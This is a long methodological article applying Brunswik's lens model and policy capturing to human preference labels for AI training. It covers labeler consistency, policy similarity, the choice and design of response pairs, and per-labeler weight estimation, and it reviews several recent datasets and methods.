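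Suppose Ruth's and Omar's weights are logistic, so that a total of 2.5 gives Ruth a 92% chance of picking the first response instead of a certainty. If caution and detail are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, G is 0.47 and each labeler's R is 0.75. Ruth and Omar should then agree on roughly 59% of pairs, and each should repeat their own choice on roughly 70%. Two labelers who shared Ruth's weights would also agree on about 70%. Different weights therefore account for about 11 of the 41 points of disagreement, and inconsistency accounts for the other 30.

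In a 2022 newsletter from the Brunswik Society, Jason Beckstead describes a "bifocal" lens model equation that mixes the two kinds of regression. It compares a clinician's numerical estimates of risk, modeled with linear regression, with the same clinician's yes-or-no decisions to act, modeled with logistic regression. Some of the mismatch came from clinicians' personal thresholds for acting, which were unrelated to their use of the cues. Labelers also need a threshold when they mark single responses as acceptable or unacceptable, though not when they choose between two responses. Two labelers marking single responses could weigh everything identically and still disagree because one has a higher threshold.

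### What a low R can mean

A careful labeler can have a low R. Doherty and colleagues describe 1 − R² as a measure of inconsistency, but this is accurate only if the model contains every cue the person uses and combines them as the person does.

Omar might dislike responses that open with flattery. If nobody measured flattery, the policy fitted to his choices will mispredict many of them, and he will look careless. Another labeler might want exactly one warning and find three as bad as none. A model that assigns a single weight to the number of warnings could put that weight near zero, making the labeler's choices look almost random even though they always follow the same rule. A third might reject any response with a wrong dosage, however good the rest of it is, so the amount of detail matters only when the dosage is right. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*,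 note that when people combine cues in a way that isn't additive, it may be difficult or impossible to say how important any one cue is.

A positive C can be a sign that the model is incomplete. For example, if both labelers dislike flattery and the model leaves it out, their residuals will rise and fall together and C will be positive. But if only Omar dislikes it, C can be close to zero while his R remains misleadingly low, so a small C doesn't prove that the model is complete.

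Repeated cases are a better check. Dhami and Mumpower explain that Hammond's group came to distinguish cognitive control from *repeat reliability*, which the group called consistency. Repeat reliability is how often, or how closely, a person gives the same judgment when the same case returns. It doesn't depend on the choice of cues. It also limits R, because no model can predict the part of a judgment that changes from one occasion to the next. If a person's two sets of ratings correlate at 0.81, R cannot exceed 0.90, the square root of 0.81.

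Suppose a labeler's repeated ratings correlate at 0.81, but the fitted policy's R is only 0.60. The policy accounts for 36% of the variance in the ratings, and 19% is inconsistency. The remaining 45% is stable variance that the model doesn't capture. Telling this labeler to concentrate would be unfair and useless, and the analyst should look for another cue or a different rule. If the repeated ratings had correlated at only 0.40, an R of 0.60 would be close to the best any model could achieve.

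Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide up disagreement in a similar way in their 2021 book *Noise*. They define noise as unwanted variability in judgments. Part of it is what they call stable pattern noise, which comes from lasting differences in how people respond to particular cases. Another part is *occasion noise*, which comes from the same person judging the same case differently at different times. The squares of the two add up:

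(pattern noise)² = (stable pattern noise)² + (occasion noise)²

Doherty and colleagues match occasion noise to low R and stable pattern noise to the judgment policy, but they object to calling the latter noise, because a judgment policy "reflects the goals, values, training, and experience of the judge." The objection is even stronger for preference labels. An insurance company may want all its adjusters to value a claim identically, but a developer who asks a varied group of people what they prefer presumably wants to learn about lasting differences between them. Occasion noise is unwelcome in both settings. Doherty and colleagues also point out that *Noise* has no counterpart to G, so it offers no direct measure of how similar two people's policies are.

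### Why disagreement can outlast different weights

The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer ran many of the early conflict experiments, in which pairs moved toward a common judgment policy but kept disagreeing because they became less consistent. The standard experiment paired two people who had learned to rely on different cues, or already did, and did not know that they differed. For each of a series of cases, they made separate judgments, shared them, and discussed the case until they agreed on a joint answer. Each person then privately reconsidered their own judgment before both learned the correct answer.

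Brehmer's 1976 review presented evidence that inconsistency accounted for more of the conflict than the remaining policy differences did. People gave up their old way of weighing the cues faster than they adopted a new one. Later experiments replicated the result with other kinds of participants and tasks.

The equation shows how this can leave agreement unchanged. In an invented example, two people start with a G of 0.5 and an R of 0.9 each, so their agreement is about 0.40. After a long discussion, their G has risen to 0.9 but each person's R has fallen to 0.67, so their agreement is still about 0.40. A project manager who measured only agreement would conclude that the discussion had failed, although it had removed most of the difference in weights.

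Brehmer thought that inconsistency was also bad for trust. Someone trying to understand an erratic colleague cannot find a systematic difference to explain the disagreement, and so may start to suspect the colleague's motives. Doherty and colleagues quote Brehmer's warning of "assumptions about hidden sinister motives on the part of the other."

Labelers might not behave the same way. McCarthy (1977) argued that conflict persisted in these experiments because the tasks had correct answers, so participants were busy adapting to the task and had less reason to adapt to each other. Value-laden preference labels have no correct answers. Brehmer found that people without feedback may compromise, because doing so reduces conflict and nobody can show them that it made them less accurate. Labelers might therefore lose less consistency, or none. A study of discussion or feedback should report G and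 R separately so that readers can see whether consistency fell instead of assuming that it did or didn't.

### Unstable preferences in AI datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many labels do not record a lasting preference. To see how inconsistent people are, they looked for people who had judged the same or nearly the same thing more than once in two datasets that use numerical ratings instead of choices. In the first, PRISM, participants scored AI responses in their own conversations. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the second, *PluriHarms*, from 150 prompts that a user might send to an AI. The same 100 people each rated all 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues deliberately included many borderline prompts, so people had more room to disagree than they would in a typical dataset.

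In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of near-duplicates that the same person had scored, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of them (20%). This figure overstates inconsistency, because only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts and responses, and a consistent person might well score different responses differently. In 44 cases, the prompt, response and model were all the same, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

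The researchers sorted the 44 cases by what they thought had gone wrong:

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference made up on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 |
| Misread or misunderstood task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 |
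| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 |

The second row is the most relevant to cue weights. A neutral answer about Kanye West is balanced but also evasive, and a person may give more weight to balance on one day and to evasiveness on another. A fitted policy would average over the two days and give that person a low R. But sorting the cases required interpretation, and 18 of the 44 were small talk such as greetings and thanks, about which hardly anyone has a preference. The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people contradict themselves.

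PluriHarms had no exact repeats, so the researchers used three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent in meaning. People's ratings of the two versions were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and differed by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and a differently worded version 0. Three pairs is a very small sample, and one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

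Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent labelers changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They split the labelers at the median of an inconsistency score, and the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average. They then simulated a small labeling project by repeatedly drawing five labelers for each prompt and taking the majority verdict, with 50 as the dividing line between harmless and harmful.

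The 18.6% is hard to reconcile with the paper's appendix, where 17 prompts changed verdict when the simulation used only the more consistent labelers, and 11 changed when it used only the less consistent ones. If the simulation covered all 150 prompts, those are 11.3% and 7.3%, and only their sum is close to the published figure. Removing the less consistent labelers would then have changed the verdict on about one prompt in nine, rather than nearly one in five.

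A bigger problem is that the inconsistency score measures how much a person's ratings vary across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm or privacy, relative to random sets of that person's ratings. It doesn't measure whether the person would rate the same prompt the same way twice. Someone who rates every prompt about self-harm at 90 counts as consistent, while someone who gives 20 to a request about warning signs and 95 to a request for methods gets a high inconsistency score, even if they would give the same ratings a month later. The prompts in PluriHarms range from benign to clearly harmful by design, so a careful person's ratings should vary. This could also explain why the "consistent" labelers were stricter, because people who rate almost everything near the top of the scale have little room to vary.

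Filtering on this score could therefore remove people for having a different judgment policy. Li and colleagues found some evidence of stable differences in the same data. Personal traits such as education and experience of online abuse explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when interactions between traits were included. Traits also changed how much particular content affected ratings. For instance, the effect of harm to children varied slightly with a person's politics. These effects are small, but broad traits are a rough proxy for an individual's weights.

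Real repeats would settle much of this. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing each labeler 5–8% of their items again, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. Each repeat should come at least 20 items later, preferably in another session. They estimate that 5% repetition would add $250 to a $5,000 project with 10,000 judgments. They also acknowledge that repeats cannot show why consistent labelers differ. One labeler may always take "helpful" to mean informative while another always takes it to mean supportive. Both would be perfectly reliable and their fitted weights would differ, but the cause might be a vague instruction that each would gladly have read the other way.

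## Choosing comparisons that can reveal a difference

Ruth and Omar made the same choice between Responses A and B, and a thousand more pairs like that one would not have revealed a difference between them. Preference datasets usually contain whatever responses the models happened to write, but policy-capturing researchers choose their cases deliberately. The bail study mentioned earlier is a useful template because its designer gave reasons for nearly every design decision. *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (Dhami and Ayton, 2001) reports the main findings, and Dhami's doctoral thesis of the same name describes the design in full.

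Of the 41 cases, 27 were for fitting a judgment policy, and the rest were the seven repeats and seven test cases described earlier. Under a common rule for regression, nine cues would require at least 122 cases, but the total was kept lower because of fatigue. In a pilot, 20 law students who were told to stop when they felt bored or tired completed only about 40 cases.

The nine cues could combine in 7,776 ways. Dhami used software to pick 27 combinations in which the cues were uncorrelated, so that a small set could still separate the cues' weights. Using so few combinations requires assuming that each cue has the same effect whatever the others are. A similar set of AI responses could not identify a labeler who cares about detail only when the dosage is right.

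### Listing the cues

Dhami compiled a long list of possible cues from reading, interviews and courtroom visits. The written cases varied nine of them and held eleven constant as background, including the defendant's plea and the length of the adjournment. An analyst of preference labels can look for cues in three main places.

The labeling guideline is the easiest place to start, because labelers already know its terms and a developer who finds disagreement over one of its criteria can rewrite that criterion. But people also respond to things that no guideline mentions. Earlier research suggested that magistrates' bail decisions depended partly on the defendant's race and gender and on what the police and prosecution wanted. An analyst who considered only the statute's criteria would have missed these influences.

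Labelers' stated reasons can fill some of the gaps, but they are unreliable. In the research Dhami reviews, people report using more cues than their judgments reflect, and weighing them more equally. In a 1970 experiment, participants described roughly equal weights when they had relied heavily on one cue and ignored another. Listing extra cues does little harm at this stage, because an irrelevant cue should get a weight near zero. Omissions are more serious. Stated weights also lean toward what sounds respectable, and few labelers will write that they chose a response because it flattered them.

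Automated discovery uses software to search responses for features that predict people's choices. It can find cues that nobody notices or admits to using, but it can also pick out a feature that merely accompanies the one people care about, such as bullet points in better-organized responses.

It makes sense to start the list of cues with those in the guideline, add reasons that several labelers give, and use automated discovery to look for what is missing. The analyst then has to cut the list, because every extra cue requires more pairs. Factual accuracy is a good candidate to hold constant, since errors would otherwise mix questions of fact with questions of value. But an analyst can't estimate the weight of a cue that never varies, so they should not hold constant anything that labelers might plausibly disagree about.

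### Getting responses that differ

Even a well-chosen cue is useless if the responses barely differ on it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives strong evidence that ordinary sampling often produces such responses. (The lead author is not the Zhang of *Diverging Preferences*.) The researchers asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. For most prompts, they had selected two responses to represent opposite values, such as religious tradition and secular reasoning, and a third to be balanced. People's choices varied widely within every country.

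The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts and used an AI judge to classify the answers. In English, the models leaned almost entirely toward secular values and self-expression. When a model wrote four independent responses to a prompt, at least one leaned traditional only 15% of the time on average, and at least one favored "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, 30% of the time. Labelers who want a traditional answer cannot show that preference when none of the four responses leans traditional. Increasing the randomness of the models' word choices did not reliably help.

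The researchers addressed this by asking one model for all the responses at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised the two figures to 60% and 53%.

The researchers also tested whether the choice of responses affects what a model can learn. For prompts from PRISM, an AI judge picked the response that better fitted a given value, and the researchers trained models on those choices. With ordinary responses, the fine-tuned models expressed the value hardly more than the originals did, even though PRISM's own responses came from 21 different models. With deliberately varied responses, the fine-tuned models expressed the value better than the originals in roughly 70–90% of comparisons. Since the same judge applied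 the same value throughout, the improvement must have come from the responses. Human labelers are less consistent, so they could produce a smaller improvement.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 labelers in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, a labeler picks the best of four responses. On the first turn of a conversation, three of the four come from negatively correlated sampling and the fourth is a model's default answer. Labelers explained 44% of their choices in writing.

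Community Alignment is one of the better public sources for policy capturing because its median labeler made 67 comparisons, more than each magistrate did, and at least 10 people judged each of 2,582 prompts. But policy similarity (G) requires two people's predictions for the same cases, and labelers wrote their own prompts after the opening turn. The median labeler had only 26 conversations, so anyone else could have judged at most about 26 of those 67 comparisons.

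Asking for responses with "diverse values" does not guarantee that they will differ on the cues an analyst cares about. For a grieving user, it might produce a religious reply and a secular reply that are equally cautious. An analyst interested in caution should ask for responses that differ in caution, then measure how cautious they are before paying anyone to label them.

### Separating cues that go together

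Deliberately varying the replies can make several features change together. If the religious reply is also warmer and longer, the analyst cannot tell which of the three features attracted a labeler. When the differences in two features correlate at ρ across comparisons, the variance of each estimated weight in an ordinary regression is 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be if the features were uncorrelated and varied as much. This factor is 1.6 at a correlation of 0.6 and 5.3 at 0.9, so a modest correlation is tolerable, but a correlation of 0.9 requires about five times as many labels for the same precision.

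One way to reduce the correlation is to generate many more pairs than needed and keep those in which the cues conflict. If caution and detail correlate at 0.6 and follow a normal distribution, they point in opposite directions in about 30% of pairs. In most of these pairs neither cue differs by much, so the analyst should look for large conflicts, like the one between responses C and D. Adding conflicting pairs at random until the correlation reaches zero would leave each weight exactly as uncertain as before, because the smaller differences would cancel the benefit of the lower correlation. It would still help show which weight is larger.

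The alternative is to write the missing combinations. For the question about sleeping tablets, a writer or a model could produce four answers: one with only a warning, one with only an explanation, one with both, and one with neither. This gives the analyst close control over the cues, but the edits may also change tone or fluency, and some combinations won't work, such as an answer that is both very short and very detailed.

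### Realistic or uncorrelated pairs

Brunswik objected to artificial combinations in general. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) explains that he thought people adapt to the patterns of their surroundings, including which cues occur together. Someone who cannot see one cue relies on another that usually accompanies it. An experiment that makes every cue independent removes the patterns people have learned to use, so the results may describe behavior that occurs only in the experiment.

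He also accused psychologists of a double standard, because they sampled people carefully so that they could generalize to other people but made no similar effort to sample situations. He proposed *representative design*, in which researchers draw cases at random from the situations they want to describe and use statistics afterward to separate the effects of the cues. In one study, an experimenter followed a student for four weeks, stopping her at random moments to have her estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. For preference labels, the equivalent is a random sample of real prompts with the responses the developer's model gives to them.

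The evidence that this changes the fitted weights is mixed. Dhami and colleagues found only two published studies that compared the same people's judgment policies under both kinds of design. In one, livestock experts appeared to use 9 to 11 cues when judging the breeding quality of artificial pigs described on paper, but fewer than three when judging photographs of real ones. However, there were only eight photographs, too few for any regression to reliably detect many cues. In the other study, business students choosing cars weighted two cues differently under the two designs, but the two sets of fitted policies predicted their later ratings equally well. Of seven less rigorous comparisons, four found differences and three did not.

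Correlated cues may be a bigger problem for preference labels than they were for bail decisions. Dhami's thesis reports few correlations among the cues in real hearings, so the artificial cases were probably similar to real ones in that respect. In AI responses, long answers have room for more detail and warnings, so length, detail and warnings will probably be correlated.

The best option is usually a compromise in which an analyst starts from real prompts and model-written responses, selects pairs with large conflicts, and discards any that no real system would produce. Brunswik similarly left out unrealistic faces in a 1937 study. Screening out unrealistic cases takes little effort, but Dhami and colleagues reviewed 143 policy-capturing studies and found that only two of the 76 that combined cues artificially, in all possible arrangements or a selection of them, had done it.

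Pairs selected for conflict cannot show how often labelers disagree in their normal work. A 1991 study of overconfidence illustrates the problem. People answering a selected set of general-knowledge questions were on average 66.7% confident but only 52.9% correct. When the questions compared randomly chosen German cities, they were 70.8% confident and 71.7% correct, so the apparent overconfidence depended on how the researchers picked the questions. A developer who wants both the weights and the usual rate of disagreement therefore also needs some ordinary pairs.

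### Repeats, reserved pairs and a fixed format

Those ordinary pairs can also be held out to test the fitted policies. Dhami mixed seven holdout cases in with the others, but they were as artificial as the cases used for fitting. A random sample of ordinary pairs is a harder test because it shows whether weights fitted to selected pairs still predict choices in normal work. If there is room, the holdout should also include a few selected pairs, so that a failure on the ordinary pairs is easier to explain. All pairs from one prompt should stay on the same side of the split, or the test will be too easy.

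Dhami repeated seven cases drawn at random from the 27, changing the defendants' names and putting the repeats at the end so that identical cases were unlikely to appear together. Agreement between each magistrate's first and second decisions averaged 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Twenty-nine magistrates had perfect scores and 12 scored below 0.40. These individual scores are rough, because with only seven repeats, one changed decision lowers a person's raw agreement by 14 percentage points. The magistrates may also have been tired by the end. Spreading repeats through the later part of the task would reduce the effect of fatigue, and reversing the order of the two responses in some repeats would expose labelers who tend to pick whichever comes first.

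Repeats also need to use the original task format. In the CoMeDi workshop paper *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) examined whether disagreement comes mainly from the items, the labelers or the format. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of responses, both by rating each response from 1 to 5 and by choosing between the two. Each pair went to two students, who judged it in both formats.

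Students agreed with each other about as much in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for preferences, but they disagreed about different items. The overlap between the two sets of sharply disputed items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. When the researchers converted the ratings into preferences, students matched their own choices in the other format 60% of the time, about as often as two different students matched each other in the preference format (59%).

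Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the experimental design than on the items. Their data do not fully support this, because nobody repeated a task in the same format. Some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, which would also alter the list of disputed items when only two people judge each one. The study also does not show how much disagreement depends on who the labelers are, because its comparison of "annotators" is between people and AI models. Still, an analyst has good reason to use the developer's normal format throughout, and not to assume that items with divided ratings will also produce disagreement when people choose between responses.

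### Recognizing a faulty design

Many design errors leave signs in the results:

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A cue's weight is very uncertain for every labeler | Responses hardly differ on the cue, or it closely follows another | Look at the cue's spread and correlations |
| Predictions fail on ordinary pairs but succeed on reserved selected pairs | The selected pairs are unrealistic | Have labelers mark implausible responses |
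| Predictions fail on both | Too many cues for the number of pairs, or an inconsistent labeler | Remove cues and compare with the repeats |
| Choices change when the responses swap places | The labeler favors one position | Add a term for position to the model |
| A weight changes sign when another cue enters the model | The two cues are correlated | Refit on random halves of the pairs |

A cue's weight may change sign when another cue is added to the model, and the new estimate may still be correct. Suppose Omar rates how much better one response is than the other, with a weight of 2 for detail and −1 for length, because he dislikes padding. Detail and length have equal variance and correlate at 0.8. If the analyst's cue list includes only length, the fitted weight for length will be −1 + 0.8 × 2 = 0.6, and Omar will appear to like long responses. Adding detail to the model changes the weight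 for length to −1, which is correct.

A weight's sign can also change by chance when cues are closely correlated, because few pairs show which cue matters. If length keeps a negative weight in both random halves, the omitted cue is the more likely explanation. If the sign keeps changing, Omar needs to judge more pairs in which length and detail conflict before anyone tells him how he weighs either.

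## Fitting a judgment policy for each labeler

Once Omar has judged enough pairs in which length and detail conflict, an analyst can estimate his weights from his choices alone. The usual tool is logistic regression:

P(Omar picks the first response) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + …))

Each d is how much the first response exceeds the second on one cue, and each b is Omar's weight for that cue. The constant a captures any habit of picking whichever response comes first. Software searches for the values of a and the b's that make his actual choices most probable. The result is in effect a small reward model of one person, in which a weighted sum of cues replaces the reward gap.

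One extra unit of a cue multiplies the odds that a labeler picks a response by e raised to the cue's weight. If Ruth's weight for caution is 2, one extra unit of caution multiplies those odds by e², or about 7.4. Analysts usually standardize the cues first, dividing each difference by its standard deviation, so they can compare a weight for length with a weight for warmth.

Logistic weights also depend on consistency, which makes them tricky to compare across people. A colleague who trades caution against detail exactly as Ruth does, but with more lapses, might get weights of 1 and 0.25 instead of her 2 and 0.5. Their caution weights differ by a full point even though their judgment policies are the same (G = 1). Random lapses shrink a weight toward zero but don't reverse its sign, so an analyst who finds a gap in one weight should check the ratios between weights, or the signs, before calling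 it a difference in judgment policy.

### Borrowing information from the group

Separate regressions don't work well when a labeler has made few relevant choices. Suppose only three of Omar's pairs set a prose answer against a bulleted list, and he chose prose all three times. No finite weight on prose fits best, because a larger weight always makes his choices more probable. The software will either report an enormous weight or fail.

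A multilevel model fits all the labelers together. It assumes that their weights for a cue follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, often called the slope spread. Each labeler's estimate then becomes a compromise between their own choices and the group:

combined estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the person's own estimate. The formula is approximate for choices, because their errors aren't normally distributed. When s is large, w is small and the model pulls the estimate most of the way to the group mean. This makes sense because an extreme result from ten comparisons is more likely to be luck than the same result from 180.

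The table uses μ = −0.37 and τ = 0.42 for the preference for prose over lists, both taken from a study described below. The negative μ means that the average labeler prefers lists. Suppose Omar's own choices give a weight of +0.30.

| Omar's comparisons | Smallest possible standard error | Weight on his own estimate | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 31% | −0.16 |
| 67 | 0.24 | 75% | +0.13 |
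| 180 | 0.15 | 89% | +0.23 |

With ten comparisons, the model estimates that Omar leans toward lists, although his own choices leaned toward prose. That is the best guess without other information about him, but he could reasonably object to seeing it presented as his preference.

Pulling estimates toward the mean also makes labelers look more alike than they are, while separate regressions make them look more different because sampling error adds to the real variation. With 67 comparisons per labeler, a true spread of 0.42 would appear as roughly 0.49 in the separate estimates and 0.36 in the combined ones. τ itself is the better measure of how much labelers differ. The same approach to estimation is useful wherever data are scarce. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) applies it to scoring rubrics with only five reference scores each, too few to estimate a slope for any rubric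 alone.

The model has to let the weights vary between labelers, which many published models don't. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven people compared 20 pairs of stories, and the analyses gave each person an intercept for their overall lean toward stories by reasoning models. People varied more than pairs did in 12 of 18 analyses. Like leniency in the HealthBench analysis, an intercept doesn't show which qualities a person prefers.

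An intercept for each labeler is still worth including, because many judgments from one person are less informative about people in general than the same number from different people. *Who and What?* (2026) reanalyzed POPQUORN, a dataset of text ratings, and found that adding these intercepts more than tripled the standard errors of the demographic effects. Several effects no longer looked highly significant.

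### Automated cues and individual slopes

*What's In My Human Feedback?*, published at the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, comes closest to doing all this with real preference labels. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, then followed these steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a list of 1,536 numbers that reflect its meaning. Subtracting one list from the other represents how the two responses differ.
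2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, learns to rebuild each difference from a few features at a time. It has 32 features, of which about four are active for a typical pair, and it never sees which response people chose.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis." A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers drop the feature if the results don't correlate significantly with its values.
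4. A logistic regression estimates how each feature affects people's choices, controlling for the difference in length.
5. For the Community Alignment dataset, which identifies its labelers, the researchers repeat the regression for each person and pool the results into a group mean and a slope spread.

The descriptions in step 3 are the weakest part of the method. Their correlation with the features they describe averaged only 0.33 across seven datasets, so a phrase like "narrative prose, not lists" only loosely describes what the feature measures. The researchers treat the descriptions as a starting point and recommend reading pairs with a range of feature values. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reported a similar problem with a reward model built from readable components. Five raters found the components' patterns more coherent than those of other models, but did not rate their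 written descriptions significantly better.

Still, the features predict choices fairly well. The researchers used AUROC (which they call AUC) to measure how well the features separate pairs where the labeler picked the first response from pairs where they picked the second. The features averaged 0.672, compared with 0.766 for a reward model trained on the same labels and 0.5 for guessing. They retained an average of 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, ranging from 30% on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset, to 93% on the LMArena chatbot comparisons, with Community Alignment at about 70%. A low share means people were responding to things the features missed.

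The one clear result from the individual slopes was that labelers differed far more over prose versus lists than over anything else, with a standard deviation of 0.42. The next largest was 0.22, for responding to drafting requests with prose instead of an outline or template, which may partly reflect the same taste. The researchers estimate that 18% of labelers prefer paragraphs to lists, unlike the majority. This is about what a normal distribution with a mean of −0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.42 implies, so it estimates how many such labelers there are without identifying them.

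Each labeler's regression includes only one feature plus length, so a dislike of anything else that tends to accompany prose would look like a dislike of prose. The spread in weights also partly reflects differences in how consistent labelers are. Lapses can't turn a preference for lists into a preference for prose, but the 18% estimate assumes that weights are normally distributed. Counting the labelers whose own estimates are clearly positive would help check this figure.

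The researchers also tested whether individual slopes help predict new choices. They fitted a general model to the less active labelers, then adjusted only the prose weight for each more active labeler, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This raised AUC on the person's other conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is statistically significant but small, partly because the prose feature is active in only 16% of pairs, so a better weight for it leaves most predictions unchanged. The result is decent evidence that labelers differ in how they weigh prose, though it gives little reason to think that knowing a person's weight would make their choices much easier to predict.

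### How many comparisons are enough

Each comparison adds p(1 − p)d² to the information about a weight, where p is the predicted chance of picking the first response and d is the standardized cue difference. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4 and d² averages 1, n comparisons provide at most n/4, and the standard error is at least 2/√n. The median Community Alignment labeler made 67 comparisons, so the standard error is at least 0.24 for one such labeler's weight and at least 0.35 for the difference between two such labelers' weights.

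If the slope spread is 0.42, the difference between two randomly chosen labelers has a standard deviation of 0.42 × √2, or 0.59. With 67 comparisons each, an ordinary significance test at the 5% level would detect a difference of that size only about 40% of the time. To detect it 80% of the time, the standard error of the difference has to fall to 0.59/2.8, or about 0.21, which takes about 180 comparisons from each person. Other cues are harder:

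| Cue | Slope spread | Typical difference | Comparisons each for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, not lists | 0.42 | 0.59 | 180 |
| Sustainability | 0.22 | 0.31 | 650 |
| Outdoor activities | 0.07 | 0.10 | 6,400 |

Even the first row is optimistic, because half of all pairs of labelers differ by less than 0.40 on prose and would need at least 390 comparisons each. Comparing a labeler with the group mean doesn't help either, because the standard error and the typical difference shrink by the same factor.

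This calculation is valid only if the published slopes use standardized cues. *What's In My Human Feedback?* reports scaling each feature to a standard deviation of 1 before the regression, and its results are consistent with that. A feature that is active in 16% of pairs, always with the same strength, has a value of 2.5 standard deviations when active. A weight of −0.37 then predicts that a prose response beats a list 28% of the time and loses 72% of the time, a gap of 43 percentage points. The paper reports a gap of 48 points.

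The same arithmetic shows why 180 is a minimum. Of 67 comparisons, only about 11 would set prose against a list. Choices on those pairs are also lopsided, so each one is less informative than in the formula's best case. For two labelers 0.59 apart and centered on the group mean, the requirement rises to about 260 comparisons each. If the analyst tests all 31 usable features and tightens the significance threshold to match, even the best case requires about 360 comparisons instead of 180.

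The dataset's format has the opposite effect, because a choice among four responses can provide about 1.5 times as much information as a choice between two. However, many comparisons come from the same conversation, so they are not fully independent.

A better design would help far more than a larger sample. If every pair contrasted prose with a list as strongly as the active pairs do, about 41 comparisons from each labeler would be as informative as 260. This reduction applies to one cue at a time, so the analyst has to decide in advance which differences are worth finding.

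The existing Community Alignment data can show that labelers disagree about prose, but they can't place most individual labelers on a side. The slope spread combines evidence from many people, so it can be fairly precise even when each person's weight is not. To check this, the researchers randomly split the labelers with at least 200 annotations into two halves and estimated every feature's spread in each half. The two halves' rankings of features by spread correlated at 0.77.

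### Rules, attributes and reward features

Other methods describe preferences without estimating a separate weight for each cue. Choosing among them means trading readability against predictive accuracy, and most have had little testing on individual people.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) summarizes labelers' choices as a short list of written rules. A language model generates principles that could explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output." The software groups similar principles, keeps one from each group, and tests how well each one reproduces the original choices. The best become a "constitution," which another model can use to label new pairs.

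To check that the model followed the constitution and not its own taste, the researchers reversed the human labels in the AlpacaEval dataset. The model matched 61% of the reversed labels on unseen pairs with a constitution and 34% without one. They also wrote constitutions for two individual users, based on 9 and 12 choices. Each constitution improved predictions for its own user but not for the other. With so few choices there was no separate test set, so a principle could have fit the choices by chance. A principle that favored responses at random would match at least eight of nine choices about 2% of the time, so a search through 100 such principles would turn up about two that did.

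Labelers could easily read and dispute these rules, but the rules have no weights. Ruth and Omar might both get "prefer responses with warnings" and "prefer detailed responses," which would hide the difference between them. Findeis and colleagues suggest adding a regression. In a comparison on five datasets, *What's In My Human Feedback?* found that 43 of its 50 top features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The paper's researchers ran the comparison themselves, and they note that the two methods find different things and that the principles tend to be broader.

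*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) predicts which of two Reddit comments got more net votes in a given community, using 19 named attributes that include formality, humor and values such as tradition. A large language model rewrites comments to change one attribute at a time, and small models learn from the rewrites to recognize each attribute. The final model was right 84.9% of the time across 45 communities, compared with 83.7% for the best method without attributes, so using named attributes did not reduce accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 69.3% on comments from a later period.

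Unlike cue weights, its weights describe communities, are always positive, and sum to one. They measure how much an attribute matters to the prediction, but not whether people like it. Longer comments, for example, did slightly better in a history forum and slightly worse in a forum for animated images. An analyst would have to recover that direction separately before telling people about their preferences.

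*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) fits weights to each individual. Its model learns a set of features from many people's labels, using a record of who gave each label. It then freezes the features and fits a new person's weights by logistic regression. In tests on simulated people, who each liked or disliked 13 hidden properties of the text, the model used ten examples from each new person and predicted about 70% of their other choices. Two general-purpose language models, both now old, did no better than chance with the same examples. Further tests used reward models as the raters, so the method's accuracy on individual humans is still unknown.

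The learned features have no names, and their weights have no fixed meaning. Doubling a feature and halving every labeler's weight for it changes no predictions, and neither does blending two features and adjusting the weights to compensate. The analyst could still calculate G, which depends only on predictions, and tell Ruth and Omar how similar their judgment policies are, but not what they disagree about.

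| Method | What it describes | Accuracy | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What's In My Human Feedback?* | A group's weights, with some individual slopes | AUC of 0.69 on Community Alignment; reward model 0.77 | Short descriptions that fit loosely |
| Findeis and colleagues | A group or person, as rules | 61% on reversed labels; 34% without the rules | Plain sentences without weights |
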